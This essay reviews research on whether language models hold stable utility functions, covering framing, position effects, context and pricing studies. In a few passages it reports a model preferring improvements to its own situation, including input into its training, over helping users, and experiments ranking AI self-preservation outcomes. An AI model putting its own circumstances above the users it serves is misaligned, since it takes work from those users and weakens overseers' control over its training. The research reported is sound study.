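The researchers' most modest conclusion is that a single utility function describes the choices of large models better than those of small ones. They also conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense", that the models' activations contain representations of utility, and that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions.

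The results support the modest conclusion for forced choices, but a good fit on one question format doesn't show that the ranking holds under others. In the gambling experiments, a researcher who collected only people's choices could have fitted a utility function, predicted further choices with it, and never discovered that the prices people put on the gambles implied a different ranking.

Memory can't explain this consistency, although it is a common explanation of consistency in people. In the experiments on coherent arbitrariness, people could remember an early answer that an arbitrary number had influenced and keep their later answers in line with it. The models in *Utility Engineering* answered each forced choice in a separate call, with no record of their previous answers. If GPT-4o chooses the kayak over the mug, the mug over a pencil, and the kayak over the pencil in separate conversations,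 it can't be making the last choice fit the others. The agreement has to come from the weights and the wording of the question, which the calls share.

This is strong evidence against the claim that nothing relevant exists before the question. The weights must contain something that orders hundreds of outcomes in much the same way each time. But the shared wording could still influence the order. If everyone in an anchoring experiment had the same last two digits in their social security number, their prices might agree very well, but researchers couldn't tell from the data that different digits would have produced different prices. Researchers have to change the question to separate what comes from the weights alone from what depends on the wording.

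One of the researchers accepted part of this in the online discussion. He agreed that the models contain no single utility function, because letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. He thinks the models still have utilities in a meaningful sense, but that how good an outcome seems to a model depends on how much computation it can use to consider it. This claim is weaker than the stored-ranking view because it allows the ranking to change with the way the model answers.

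A stable order can also have several explanations. Chawla and colleagues found that some models give consistent answers about which of two cities is larger, but this doesn't show that the models value large cities. When a model says which outcome it would prefer, it may rely on an equally stable judgement of what most people would call better. More capable models have more similar fitted utilities, and the researchers suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text. A tendency to choose what most people would call better is still a preference, but it might not affect the model's behaviour when it is writing code or booking a flight.

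### Forced answers and the default persona

Critics also objected to the forced choice. Someone who has to choose between two strange scenarios may think the question is flawed and pick a letter only because the format requires one. Their answer may have little to do with what they would do in real life. Defenders of the paper replied that meaningless answers would not fit a utility function so well, and that a random utility model records arbitrary answers as indifference. These replies cover arbitrary answers, but not answers that are consistent within the experiment and have no bearing on anything outside it.

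One of the researchers argued that hypothetical preferences would still matter. If a man says he hates people from a certain country, most of us would be worried even without evidence that he would harm them. That is a good reason to study what models say about hypothetical cases, but it isn't evidence of what they would do in real ones.

The other objection was that the results describe only the default persona, the character a model adopts when it isn't told to be anyone else. A long conversation, or instructions from a company using the model, might lead to different values. The researchers agreed that personas change the results. When they told a model that it was a particular politician, the utilities of the Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez personas had a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. A short addition to the prompt can therefore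 make the same model rank outcomes very differently.

They replied that the ranking is stable within the default persona. They placed the forced choices after long records of software repairs and found that the utilities barely moved as the records grew longer. This rules out the idea that length alone disturbs the ranking. The test is still mild, because a broken plotting library has no bearing on whether to save a child from a terminal illness. Even a person who constructs preferences from cues in the context would find little there to use.

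### When the answer depends on the position

Position effects remain even in the best-fitting models, and *Utility Engineering* interprets them as a way of expressing indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and 3,000 dollars, it answered A, the option listed first, in both orders. It took the money in both orders when the amount was 10,000 dollars, and the car when it was 1,000 dollars. Position mattered only when the options were close in value. Across many models, pooling the answers from both orders made the utility function fit much better.

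A simpler explanation is that the model has a constant bias towards A, which decides the answer whenever the difference between the options is small. Pooling the orders would improve the fit in that case too, because it cancels much of the bias. So these results don't show that models have learned to use A to express indifference, though a position effect near a tie is compatible with a stable ranking of options that are further apart.

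Buchanan and Foster (2026) study this more directly in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return is likely to vary. The models had to answer with a single letter.

Before it produces an answer, a model gives every possible token a raw score called a logit. At the usual settings, the odds of answering A rather than B are e^(u_A − u_B), where u_A and u_B are the logits of the two letters. A gap of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance of A. Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is mathematically equivalent to a random utility model in which the logits are the average utilities and the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed and roughly bell-shaped.

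This doesn't by itself support the stored-ranking view, because logits are numbers and so always put the options in some order within a single question. To support that view, the order and the gaps between the options' logits would have to stay the same across questions.

For seven models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster could read the logits and separate out the position effect. Suppose a model favours one portfolio by 1 and the first position by 3. When the favoured portfolio comes first, the logit gap is 4 in its favour and the model picks it 98% of the time. When it comes second, the gap is 2 in favour of the other portfolio and the model picks the favoured one only 12% of the time. Pooling the answers gives 55%, which looks like near-indifference, although the portfolio's own advantage would give 73% without the position effect. If each gap is written as the first option's logit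 minus the second's, half the difference between the two gaps recovers the advantage of 1. Pooling the answers, as in *Utility Engineering*, can make a real preference look weaker than it is.

### Six checks on portfolio choices

Buchanan and Foster then tested whether the models' choices met six conditions for a stable utility function. They scored each condition from 0 to 1, where 1 means full agreement. They removed the position effect from most of the scores, but not from the reflexivity score, which measures that effect.

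| Check | What it requires | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model gives its probability to the letters on offer and not to other tokens | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely to win | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk wins | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Choices from three separate pairs don't form a cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
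| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves from worse to better than another, the model passes through indifference | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both others doesn't change the odds between them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models did well on everything that concerned the contents of the portfolios, but their choices were also affected by two things that should have made no difference, the position of an option and the presence of a useless third one. Buchanan and Foster argue that the position effect has no economic cost when the portfolios are identical, since the investor gets the same thing either way. But position also affected other choices in their data. Among the seven models with public weights, position never decided the answer when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14% of the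 pairs where a higher return came with higher risk, and 42% of those where the two portfolios had about the same estimated utility.

Google's Gemma 4 31B has the lowest score for independence, 0.122, which corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15. If the odds between two portfolios were 300 to 1, adding a third that nobody should want could reduce them to 20 to 1. The model would still favour the same portfolio, but less strongly. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not. This is a problem for exchange rates, which depend on the size of the gaps between options.

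They also estimated how much each model disliked risk. They assumed that the utility of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, was:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

A larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. For example, one portfolio might have a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, and another a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%. With β = 0.003, the utilities are about 7.1 and 8.9, so the model should choose the riskier portfolio. With β = 0.011, they are about 4.8 and 0.5, so it should choose the safer one. The estimates of β were positive for all twelve models, ranging from about 0.003 for two of Alibaba's Qwen models to 0.011 for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B.

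For the models with public weights, this formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in logit gaps on pairs the researchers chose to make estimation precise. On random pairs, it explained 48% to 71%. Some drop is unsurprising because random pairs tend to be less extreme, but the higher figures probably overstate how well the formula describes ordinary choices.

Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow the formula with a chosen β, which let them check the method against a known answer. For targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, they recovered estimates of 0.000087 and 0.00456 from pairs the model had not seen in training. Both estimates miss by more than their margins of error, but the misses are small. The experiment shows that a model's weights can implement a utility function that applies to new options, and that this method can detect one. It does not show whether ordinary training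 produces such a function.

In the untrained version of the same model, however, the estimate of β depended heavily on wording. Buchanan and Foster described the portfolios in three ways, with the same figures and nearly the same instructions. The estimate for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.0091 with the original wording, 0.0058 when the question began "You are comparing two annual financial portfolios", and 0.00015 when the figures appeared in a compact list. With the list, risk had almost no effect on the model's choices. Changing the wording altered Llama's estimate about sixtyfold, whereas the twelve models' estimates under the original wording differed by less than fourfold. Estimates for Gemma 4 31B varied much less across the wordings, from 0.0044 to 0.0050.

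## The same choice under different wordings and tasks

Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, so larger models may not have its unstable dislike of risk. Other researchers have varied how a choice is described across many more models, including the main commercial ones. But a change of answer violates description invariance only if the descriptions are equivalent, and in some of these studies that is doubtful.

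### A vote on who survives

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models from 11 families to vote for option A or option B. In the personal version of the question, a voter who chooses A will survive, and a voter who chooses B will die if less than half of people choose B. In the group version, if more than half of people choose A, those who chose B will die, and if more than half choose B, everyone will survive. In both versions, the models had to say which option they would choose if they were a living person, and could answer only with a letter.

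Each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the personal version and 68.8% of answers to the group version. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it. The 14 Claude models never chose B in the personal version and never chose A in the group version, although about a quarter of their answers were refusals or otherwise unusable. The three DeepSeek models changed least, choosing B in 25% of answers to the personal version and 35% to the group version, a difference that could be due to chance.

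Wang and Zhang describe the two versions as logically equivalent. Neither version states every outcome, so whether they are equivalent depends on what the reader assumes about the unstated ones.

| What happens in the vote | Personal version | Group version |
|---|---|---|
| Voter chooses A, most people choose A | Voter survives | Not stated |
| Voter chooses A, most people choose B | Voter survives | Voter survives |
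| Voter chooses B, most people choose A | Voter dies | Voter dies |
| Voter chooses B, most people choose B | Not stated | Voter survives |

Wang and Zhang assume, as most readers would, that people survive in the cases the texts leave unstated. Both versions then have the same rules. A is safe whatever other people do, and B is fatal unless most people choose it. (The texts also leave an exact tie unclear, but a tie among billions of voters is very unlikely.) But the text of the personal version mentions survival only in connection with A, and that of the group version only in connection with B. In each version, most models chose the option that the text linked to survival.

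This makes the result weaker evidence than the surgery example. Anyone who knows that 90 of 100 patients survive can calculate that 10 die, whereas here the models have to infer what the writer left out. Reasoning may help them do so. Without visible reasoning, the share choosing B was 5.4% in the personal version and 81.1% in the group version, a gap of about 76 percentage points. With visible reasoning, the shares were 0.3% and 25.4%, a gap of about 25 points. But the answers with reasoning may have come from different models, so we can't be sure that reasoning narrowed the gap.

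The size of the effect also depends on temperature, a setting that adjusts the model's probabilities before the program draws a token. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the most probable token. Wang and Zhang used 0.1, which raises the odds between two answers to the tenth power. If a model gives B a probability of 60%, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 58 to 1, and the program picks B 98% of the time. The 68.8% therefore reflects how many models leaned towards B more than how strongly they leaned, and a small change in the probabilities could have flipped some models' choices.

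### Sharing a pot and selling currency

A choice can also be reworded without changing any of the sums of money. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on the dictator game, in which Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If B accepts, A keeps the rest, and if B refuses, A keeps everything. Someone who cares only about their own money should therefore offer nothing. Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing, but most of the models tended to offer close to half.

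The researchers described these offers with a utility function that economists use for people who dislike unequal outcomes. If the pot is 1 and A offers a share p, the value to A is:

v(p) = (1 − p) − α max(1 − 2p, 0) − β max(2p − 1, 0)

Here 1 − p is the money A keeps, α is the penalty for keeping more than half, and β is the penalty for giving away more than half. Offering nothing is worth 1 − α and offering half is worth 0.5, so an equal split is better than offering nothing whenever α is above 0.5. For eight of the nine models that could be fitted, α was between about 1.5 and 3.7. In a review of experiments on people, both penalties averaged below 0.5.

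Cook and colleagues then disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader holds euros worth 100,000 dollars and can offer them to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer accepts a 20% discount, the trader receives 80,000 dollars and the buyer gains 20,000. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the market price for the full 100,000. These are the payoffs of a dictator game in which A offers 20% of a 100,000-dollar pot.

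In the currency version, offers from Meta's two Llama 4 models fell to zero. One of them, Scout, had a fitted α of about 2.6 in the original game. With that α, offering nothing is worth −1.6 and offering half is worth 0.5, so the fitted function predicts an equal split in both versions. A utility function that depends only on who gets how much money can't account for both sets of offers.

Scout may still have a stable preference. People who believe in sharing a windfall with another person may see no reason to give a bank a discount, and on reflection they would probably call these different problems. A utility function could allow for this by including the relationship between the two sides as well as the money. But the more such details it includes, the less we can use a function fitted to one description to predict choices under another.

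Memory of other games may also explain some of the generosity. Microsoft's Phi 4 justified offering 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of around 40–50%. That reasoning suits the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in the dictator game a refusal costs Player A nothing. Cook and colleagues found that the models often recognised the game from academic literature, and they suspect that the currency version works partly by hiding the resemblance.

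Some models' offers also depended on how the prompt presented their role. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% when advising Player A. It offered about 16% when the prompt addressed it as a participant, and about 44% when the prompt described two players and told it to be Player A. An adviser may have good reason to be less generous with someone else's money, but the model has the same stake in the other two versions. Detailed descriptions of fictional people for the model to imitate usually had less effect. They explained less than 6% of the variation in offers for each of six models, but 65% for Gemma 3.

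Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, tested whether models follow the principles they endorse by asking 23 general questions and then posing particular cases for each. The probability of following a principle differed between the general question and its cases by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because that model gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

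Some of Gu and colleagues' cases change the facts as well as the wording. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and it would swerve a car to hit one pedestrian instead of five, but not to hit two instead of five. Gu and colleagues count this as a departure from the principle, although someone can consistently accept one death and think two is too many. A better example is a worker who contributes 5% less than others and wants equal bonuses. GPT-4.1 chose wanting more money as the explanation when the worker was a colleague, but chose the difficulty of measuring performance when the worker was the model itself. Only the role changed, though the question is about motives, not which outcome the model prefers.

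### Five tasks around one choice

Models usually make choices as part of a larger task, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* tests whether that task affects the choice. Filip Trhlik and colleagues told five models that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or gave them no task. They named this deployment context at the top of the prompt and, after the two options, asked the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B. The main patterns also appeared when models had to answer with a single token.

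The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made more than 1.2 million choices in total. Unlike the prompts that told a model to be Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump, these prompts did not ask it to be someone else, although the video blog script had to be in the user's voice.

In one experiment, researchers asked which of two countries has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people, a more interesting culture, more democracy or a higher life expectancy. The experiment followed a study by Kerche and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o mini 20.3 million comparisons and concluded that it systematically favours the richer countries of the Global North. The new experiment used 15 countries and repeated each comparison 20 times in each order and context.

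For each model and question, the researchers compared every pair of contexts and tested whether the model's choices between countries differed by more than chance. They did in 37% of the 300 comparisons. If context had no effect, this kind of test would still find a difference about 5% of the time.

To test whether any change to the prompt would have the same effect, the researchers tried paraphrases and different temperatures on Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the context affected the model's choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), paraphrasing in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%). The temperature effect was no larger than expected by chance, and the paraphrasing effect was not much larger.

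Wording mattered more in the experiments by Blumer and colleagues, perhaps partly because a model has little reason to prefer Benjamin to Olivia, so small cues can determine its answer. Testing paraphrases on one kind of question can't show that paraphrasing leaves answers to every kind unchanged.

The context also affected which part of the world a model favoured. On the four matters of taste, the gap between the average ranks of northern and southern countries changed by an average of 1.9 places. Compared with their own averages, all five models leaned further towards the Global South when writing a video blog and further towards the Global North when they had no task. Random variation would not shift five models from three countries in the same direction. Mistral Small 4, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the South overall on these questions, so not all models share the northern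 bias that Kerche and colleagues found in GPT-4o mini.

The context also affected answers about facts. Choices differed in 31% of comparisons on democracy and life expectancy, compared with 40% on matters of taste. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about life expectancy differed in six of the ten pairs of contexts. A country's life expectancy doesn't change with the context of the question, so at least some of these differences must come from how a model recalls and weighs information, not from what it values.

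### A stable broad order with shifting details

The other main experiment in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* repeats the method of *Utility Engineering* in each context. The researchers chose 50 outcomes about human lives, money, animals, AI, world events and the model itself. They asked about each of the 1,225 pairs ten times in each order, and fitted a separate Thurstonian model to the choices from each context.

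The rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between pairs of contexts (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). Yet 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Each outcome had ten chances to change, one for each pair. Among all comparisons of an outcome's rank in two contexts, 21.9% showed a significant change. The average difference in rank, including changes too small to be significant, was 2.5 places out of 50.

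These results are compatible because small changes in rank barely lower a rank correlation. If all 50 outcomes swapped places with a neighbour, the correlation between the old and new rankings would still be 0.998. The list includes both a nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and no writing task is likely to change their order.

The order changed more among similar outcomes. The outcomes about human life involved preventing a death or adding a year of life in seven regions of the world. For these alone, the correlation between the two most different contexts averaged 0.71 across the models, with a low of 0.42 for Qwen3. We would expect this if a model valued lives in different regions almost equally and each context slightly raised or lowered the utilities.

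The researchers conclude that rankings were least stable for human life and self-preservation, the subjects of some of the most worrying claims in earlier work. The evidence is stronger for human life, because three of the five models put the outcomes about themselves in the same order in every context. Only Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed that order. How these outcomes rank against others can still change with the task. For six of the seven regions, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when the task was a school essay. It did so for two regions when the task was a video blog, and for none otherwise.

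Statistical significance can also give the wrong impression of which models change most. The researchers call Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most context-sensitive model and Llama 3.1 8B the least, because 33% of Claude's comparisons showed a significant change and 12% of Llama's did. But the average difference in rank was about the same, 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. Llama probably had fewer significant changes because its choices are noisier, which makes real changes harder to tell from random ones.

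The strength of the preferences was less stable than their order. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers calculated the ratio of the two fitted utilities in every context, then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. Suppose preventing a death has a utility of 2 and receiving a million dollars has a utility of 1 when the model writes an essay, but 2.5 and 0.5 when it writes a Reddit post. The ratio rises from 2 to 5, a 2.5-fold shift. Averaged over the models, the median shift was 2.47-fold, with a range from 1.69-fold for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68-fold for Claude. The ratio between human lives and large sums of money typically shifted by a factor of just under two.

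Some of that shift must be noise, because the largest of five noisy estimates will always exceed the smallest. The typical difference between two contexts was also smaller, at about 1.55-fold. For one pair of outcomes in twenty, the shift averaged 38-fold or more, but ratios this extreme can arise when a utility is close to zero. If the utility in the denominator falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the ratio grows fivefold even though that utility has hardly changed.

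These ratios differ from the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering*, so a 2.47-fold shift doesn't mean that an exchange rate of ten lives to one would become four to one or twenty-five to one. But those exchange rates are also sensitive to small changes in utility, so there is no reason to expect them to be more stable.

Context had a smaller effect on free writing. Nine models each wrote 2,500 texts on 100 topics in the five contexts, and the researchers scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The order of the models on each trait changed from one context to another, but the median difference was only 0.3 percentage points, and a tiny change can reorder models that are so close together.

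### Why a bare question has a context too

The bare question gave somewhat different results from most of the other contexts, though not wildly different ones. On the country questions, all five models were nearer the northern end of their range when asked the bare question. In the utility experiment, its ranking differed from the other rankings by an average of 2.7 places, compared with 3.0 for Reddit and about 2.3 for each of the remaining tasks. If the bare question revealed a model's real preference and the writing tasks distorted it, we might expect the bare question's results to fall somewhere in the middle.

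The models' reasoning also varied with the context. With no task, they wrote in a formal style much like a school essay and hedged more than in any other context. They usually reached a verdict in the last third of their reasoning, compared with around the middle for a news article. The researchers conclude that a prompt with no task still provides a context.

Something similar happens with people. If a stranger asks Alice whether she prefers apples or bananas and doesn't say why, she may guess that he is conducting a survey or is about to offer her a piece of fruit, and her guess can affect her answer.

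*LLMs Contain Multitudes* acknowledges that its experiments can't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in what the model infers the user expects. It argues that choices depend on context either way. That is enough for predicting what a model will do, and it supports the paper's warning that safety test results from one setting may not apply in another.

The distinction matters more for the constructed-preference view. A columnist might take one side in a newspaper and another on her blog without changing her mind, because she knows what each set of readers wants. Her stored ranking would stay the same, and her answers would combine it with a judgement about the audience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have done something similar when it gave more weight to outcomes involving debt in Reddit posts. Perhaps owing someone a million dollars makes a better post, in which case the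 model was choosing material to write about rather than stating which outcome it prefers.

An experiment could separate these explanations by telling the model what the user wants and keeping that the same in every task. If the model's choices no longer differed between tasks, the earlier differences were probably due to its guesses about the user. If the choices still differed, the task would be affecting them in some other way.

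### Changing who asks

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported tests that varied both the wording and the apparent source of a question. In one test, Anthropic offered the model pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 and asked it to complete the one it preferred. Anthropic then ranked the tasks with Elo ratings, which score chess players from their wins and losses.

Anthropic repeated this with a more casual question that didn't require the model to do the task, and with a note that other agents would complete the leftover tasks. In other versions, it asked which task seemed most enjoyable, engaging or helpful. The rankings from all versions except the "helpful" one correlated with one another at between 0.73 and 0.89. The helpfulness ranking correlated with the preference ranking at only 0.48.

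Anthropic concludes that the model's preferences are relatively robust to rewording, but that they differ from its judgments of which tasks are most helpful. The correlation of 0.48 between the two is not evidence against description invariance, because a person can also prefer one task and think another more useful. The other correlations support a stable broad order, but many individual tasks could still change rank at a correlation of 0.73. Noise in the ratings could account for some of these changes.

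Another test used improvements to its own situation that Mythos Preview had suggested in interviews, such as having some input into its training. Anthropic asked it to choose between such an improvement and giving a user minor help, such as saving them several hours. When asked plainly, it chose the improvement 59% of the time. The share rose considerably when the prompt began by saying that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team. It also rose when a note warned that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare.

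The card gives inconsistent figures for Mythos Preview. It lists 83% for the welfare-team version in one place and 91% in another, where 83% is the figure for the warning about training. The correct figures are probably 83% with the welfare team and 91% with the warning, because Claude Opus 4.6's shares rose in that order, from 47% with the plain question to 80% with the welfare team and 90% with the warning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's did too. Either way, mentioning the team raised Mythos Preview's share by at least 24 percentage points.

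Rewording made much less difference. Anthropic asked each question 30 times with different wordings and orders of the options, and Mythos Preview's answer differed from its most common answer only 8% of the time. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* similarly found that paraphrases had little effect and the surrounding task had a large one. In either case, a researcher who checked only paraphrases would have concluded that the preferences were stable.

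Mentioning the welfare team does more than reword the options, however, because it suggests that the person asking cares about the model's situation and might act on the answer. An employee might tell her manager that she doesn't mind the office noise but ask a visiting health and safety officer for a quieter desk, and she could have wanted that desk all along. The warning about training goes further, because it gives the model an argument for one of the answers.

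The asker's influence also has limits. Leading questions from interviewers shifted Mythos Preview's answers somewhat, but it typically kept the same core position. When it had to choose between a change to its own situation and refusing a mildly harmful request, such as one to write someone an insulting message, it chose the change only 12% of the time, even when the welfare team was asking. In the trade-off with minor helpfulness, the three models ranked in the same order under every version of the question.

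In the later system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model is somewhat more willing than earlier ones to choose helpfulness over its own circumstances. Its responses also repeatedly included requests that the company check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states rather than take them at face value.

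## Asking for a price and asking for a comparison

People in the gambling experiments often chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. In the closest equivalent for language models, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, 2026) asked models about the value of flights, apartments and hotel rooms in two ways and checked whether the answers agreed.

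Their reason was that developers are building assistants that read what a user wants, ask a language model to put numbers on the options, and use those numbers to pick one. This design assumes that the model's answers fit a single set of values.

### Two questions about a flight

Each prompt described a user in a sentence or two, for example as someone who mainly wants a low fare and will accept a less convenient flight to get it. An item question named one flight without a price and asked for the most this user would pay. A comparison question named two flights with their prices and asked how much the price of the second would have to change for the user to find them equally good. The answer was positive if the second flight could cost more and negative if it had to cost less.

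To connect the two kinds of answer, Ford and colleagues assumed that the utility of an offer, in dollars, is the value of the item minus its price:

U(offer) = U(item) − price

Suppose Alice can take an eight-hour flight for 300 dollars or a five-hour flight for 400. Asked the item questions, a model estimates that she would pay up to 350 dollars for the longer flight and up to 500 for the shorter one. The utilities of the two offers are then 350 − 300 = 50 and 500 − 400 = 100, so the shorter flight is better by 50 dollars. The model should therefore answer the comparison question with 50, because the two flights would be equally good if the shorter one cost 450 dollars.

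If the model answers 20, the two methods disagree by 30 dollars but both favour the shorter flight. If it answers −20, the comparison question favours the longer flight and the item questions favour the shorter one, which is a preference reversal. We can call this the price check. In general, it requires that:

comparison answer = (value of B − price of B) − (value of A − price of A)

The other test, the path check, uses only comparison questions and looks at whether differences in value add up, as differences in height do. If a six-hour flight is 30 dollars better than Alice's eight-hour flight, and the five-hour flight is 20 dollars better than the six-hour one, a direct comparison should show that the five-hour flight is 50 dollars better than the eight-hour one.

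Neither check depends on how much an hour or an airline should matter. Each item can have any value, as long as that value stays the same from one question to the next.

### How often the answers disagreed

Ford and colleagues put 300 questions to each of six models, 60 about single items and 240 about pairs of offers. They asked each question 15 times in separate calls, or 4,500 calls per model. Each model's answers fell into nine groups, one for each of three user descriptions in each of the three subjects. For each group, the researchers assigned the items the dollar values that best fit the answers, then tested whether the remaining misfit was larger than random variation would produce.

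| Model | Groups that reject a single dollar utility | Failed price checks, out of 48 | Clear reversals, out of 48 | Misfit, flights | Misfit, hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 9 | 41 (85.4%) | 6 (12.5%) | 4.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 of 9 | 37 (77.1%) | 4 (8.3%) | 2.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 9 | 40 (83.3%) | 1 (2.1%) | 4.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9 of 9 | 31 (64.6%) | 2 (4.2%) | 3.0% | 23.2% |
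| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 of 9 | 42 (87.5%) | 5 (10.4%) | 4.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 4 of 9 | 20 (41.7%) | 1 (2.1%) | 5.0% | 44.9% |

The misfit is a percentage of the average listed price. A reversal is clear when the two methods favour different offers and sampling error is unlikely to explain either result.

Qwen has the largest misfit on both flights and hotels, even though it looks the most consistent in the first columns. Its answers probably varied more from call to call, which made real disagreements harder to distinguish from random ones in the tests. A designer who chose Qwen because it failed fewer tests could get larger errors in dollars.

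The misfit may be largest for hotels partly because the researchers fitted only three values to 23 hotel questions in each group, compared with 19 values to 38 flight questions, and a fit with more adjustable values usually leaves a smaller misfit. But the gaps were also largest for hotels in the price check, which involves no fitting. Even after allowing for sampling error, the two methods' results differed by at least a quarter of the average price in 37 of 72 hotel comparisons, but in only 9 of 216 flight and apartment comparisons.

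Results on the path check varied more between models. Qwen failed 6% of these checks and Claude Opus 4.8 failed 69%, usually by smaller amounts than on the price check. In a separate test, the researchers divided four simple changes, such as a longer journey, into more and more steps. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average gap between the direct answer and the sum of the steps grew from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen. The gap was larger with sixteen steps than with two for all six models, though four changes are too few to establish a general rule. Rounding could produce this pattern, because sixteen small errors in the same direction add up.

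### Why noise doesn't explain the gaps

If a model's answers to one question typically vary by 20 dollars, the average of 15 answers varies by only about 5. The price check combines three such averages, so its result should usually fall within about 18 dollars of zero if the answers are consistent. A gap of 30 dollars would be hard to explain by chance, and harder still if it persisted with more calls.

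Averaging also addresses the objection O'Donoghue and colleagues raised about people, that unequal noise in two tasks can look like an unstable preference. When a model names a sum of money, errors equally far above and below the true value cancel out in the average, so comparison answers could be five times as noisy as item answers and still pass the price check.

Some systematic errors would pass the check. If a model overstated every item's value by 50 dollars, the errors would cancel when one value was subtracted from the other. A systematic error fails the check only if it varies between items or pairs, for example if the model exaggerates the value of a short journey when it sees a long one beside it.

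Across all six models, 211 of 288 price checks failed, but only 19 were clear reversals. The models were therefore mostly consistent about which offer was better, but not about how much better it was. As Buchanan and Foster point out about their portfolio results, unstable preference strength affects choices only when the options are nearly equal. A 30-dollar error won't change which flight Alice takes if one is better by 200 dollars, though it would matter if an assistant were bargaining for her.

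The hotels fit this explanation. They had the largest gaps but only one clear reversal in 72 comparisons, probably because the rooms ranged from half a star to five stars and from 100 to 1,000 dollars. The flights differed less from one another and had 12 of the 19 reversals. This also means we can't compare these reversal rates with those in the gambling experiments, where Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately paired bets with almost equal expected values.

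The results count against a single dollar utility for each item, but a less restrictive utility function might still fit. The formula treats every dollar as equally important. For someone on a tight budget, going from 900 to 1,000 dollars may hurt more than going from 100 to 200, so a consistent person could fail the price check. This is a serious possibility for the hotels, but it is less likely to explain the failures on flights, whose named starting offers cost between 220 and 520 dollars. Each kind of question also had only one wording, so the gaps could partly come from the wording rather than from the difference between pricing and comparing.

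### Guessing what someone else would pay

The study is limited as evidence for the constructed-preference view mainly because the models were estimating what a described user would pay, rather than reporting their own preferences. A shop assistant who guesses inconsistently about a customer's budget may still have stable tastes of her own. Ford and colleagues collected no data from people, so they can't tell which kind of question produces more accurate guesses.

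The vague descriptions don't explain the inconsistency by themselves. "I would pay somewhat more for a meaningfully shorter trip" fits many people, and a model might simulate a different one in each call. Because the checks only add and subtract, the averages would still pass both if each simulated person had consistent dollar values and the model simulated the same mix of people for both kinds of question. So the kind of question must affect either which people the model simulates or how it estimates their values.

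### Changing the format of a model's own answers

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked several small models for their own lowest selling price and highest buying price for goods such as a ceramic mug. All the tested models gave lower selling prices than buying prices, the reverse of the usual human pattern, so they can't simply have been copying people. Perhaps the word "minimum" lowered their selling prices and "maximum" raised their buying prices.

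In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how winning or losing various sums up to £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50, and to choose between gambles and sure amounts involving the same sums. They don't take the ratings as evidence that models feel anything. When each sum had its own prompt, Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at about 50 and equally large losses at about −25. If those ratings guided its choices, it should have found an even chance of winning or losing £10 attractive. But this imbalance largely disappeared when the nine models in the main experiment made choices.

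The ratings also depended on whether the model saw one sum or many. For GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, a tenfold increase in money raised the rating by only about 50% when each sum had its own prompt. When all the sums were in one prompt, the same increase multiplied the rating by between seven and ten. Larger wins still got higher ratings, so here too the order stayed the same but the gaps between ratings changed. Some of this may come from using the scale sensibly, since a rater who can see £12 on the list will avoid giving 20 pence 45 out of 50 in order to leave room for the larger sums.

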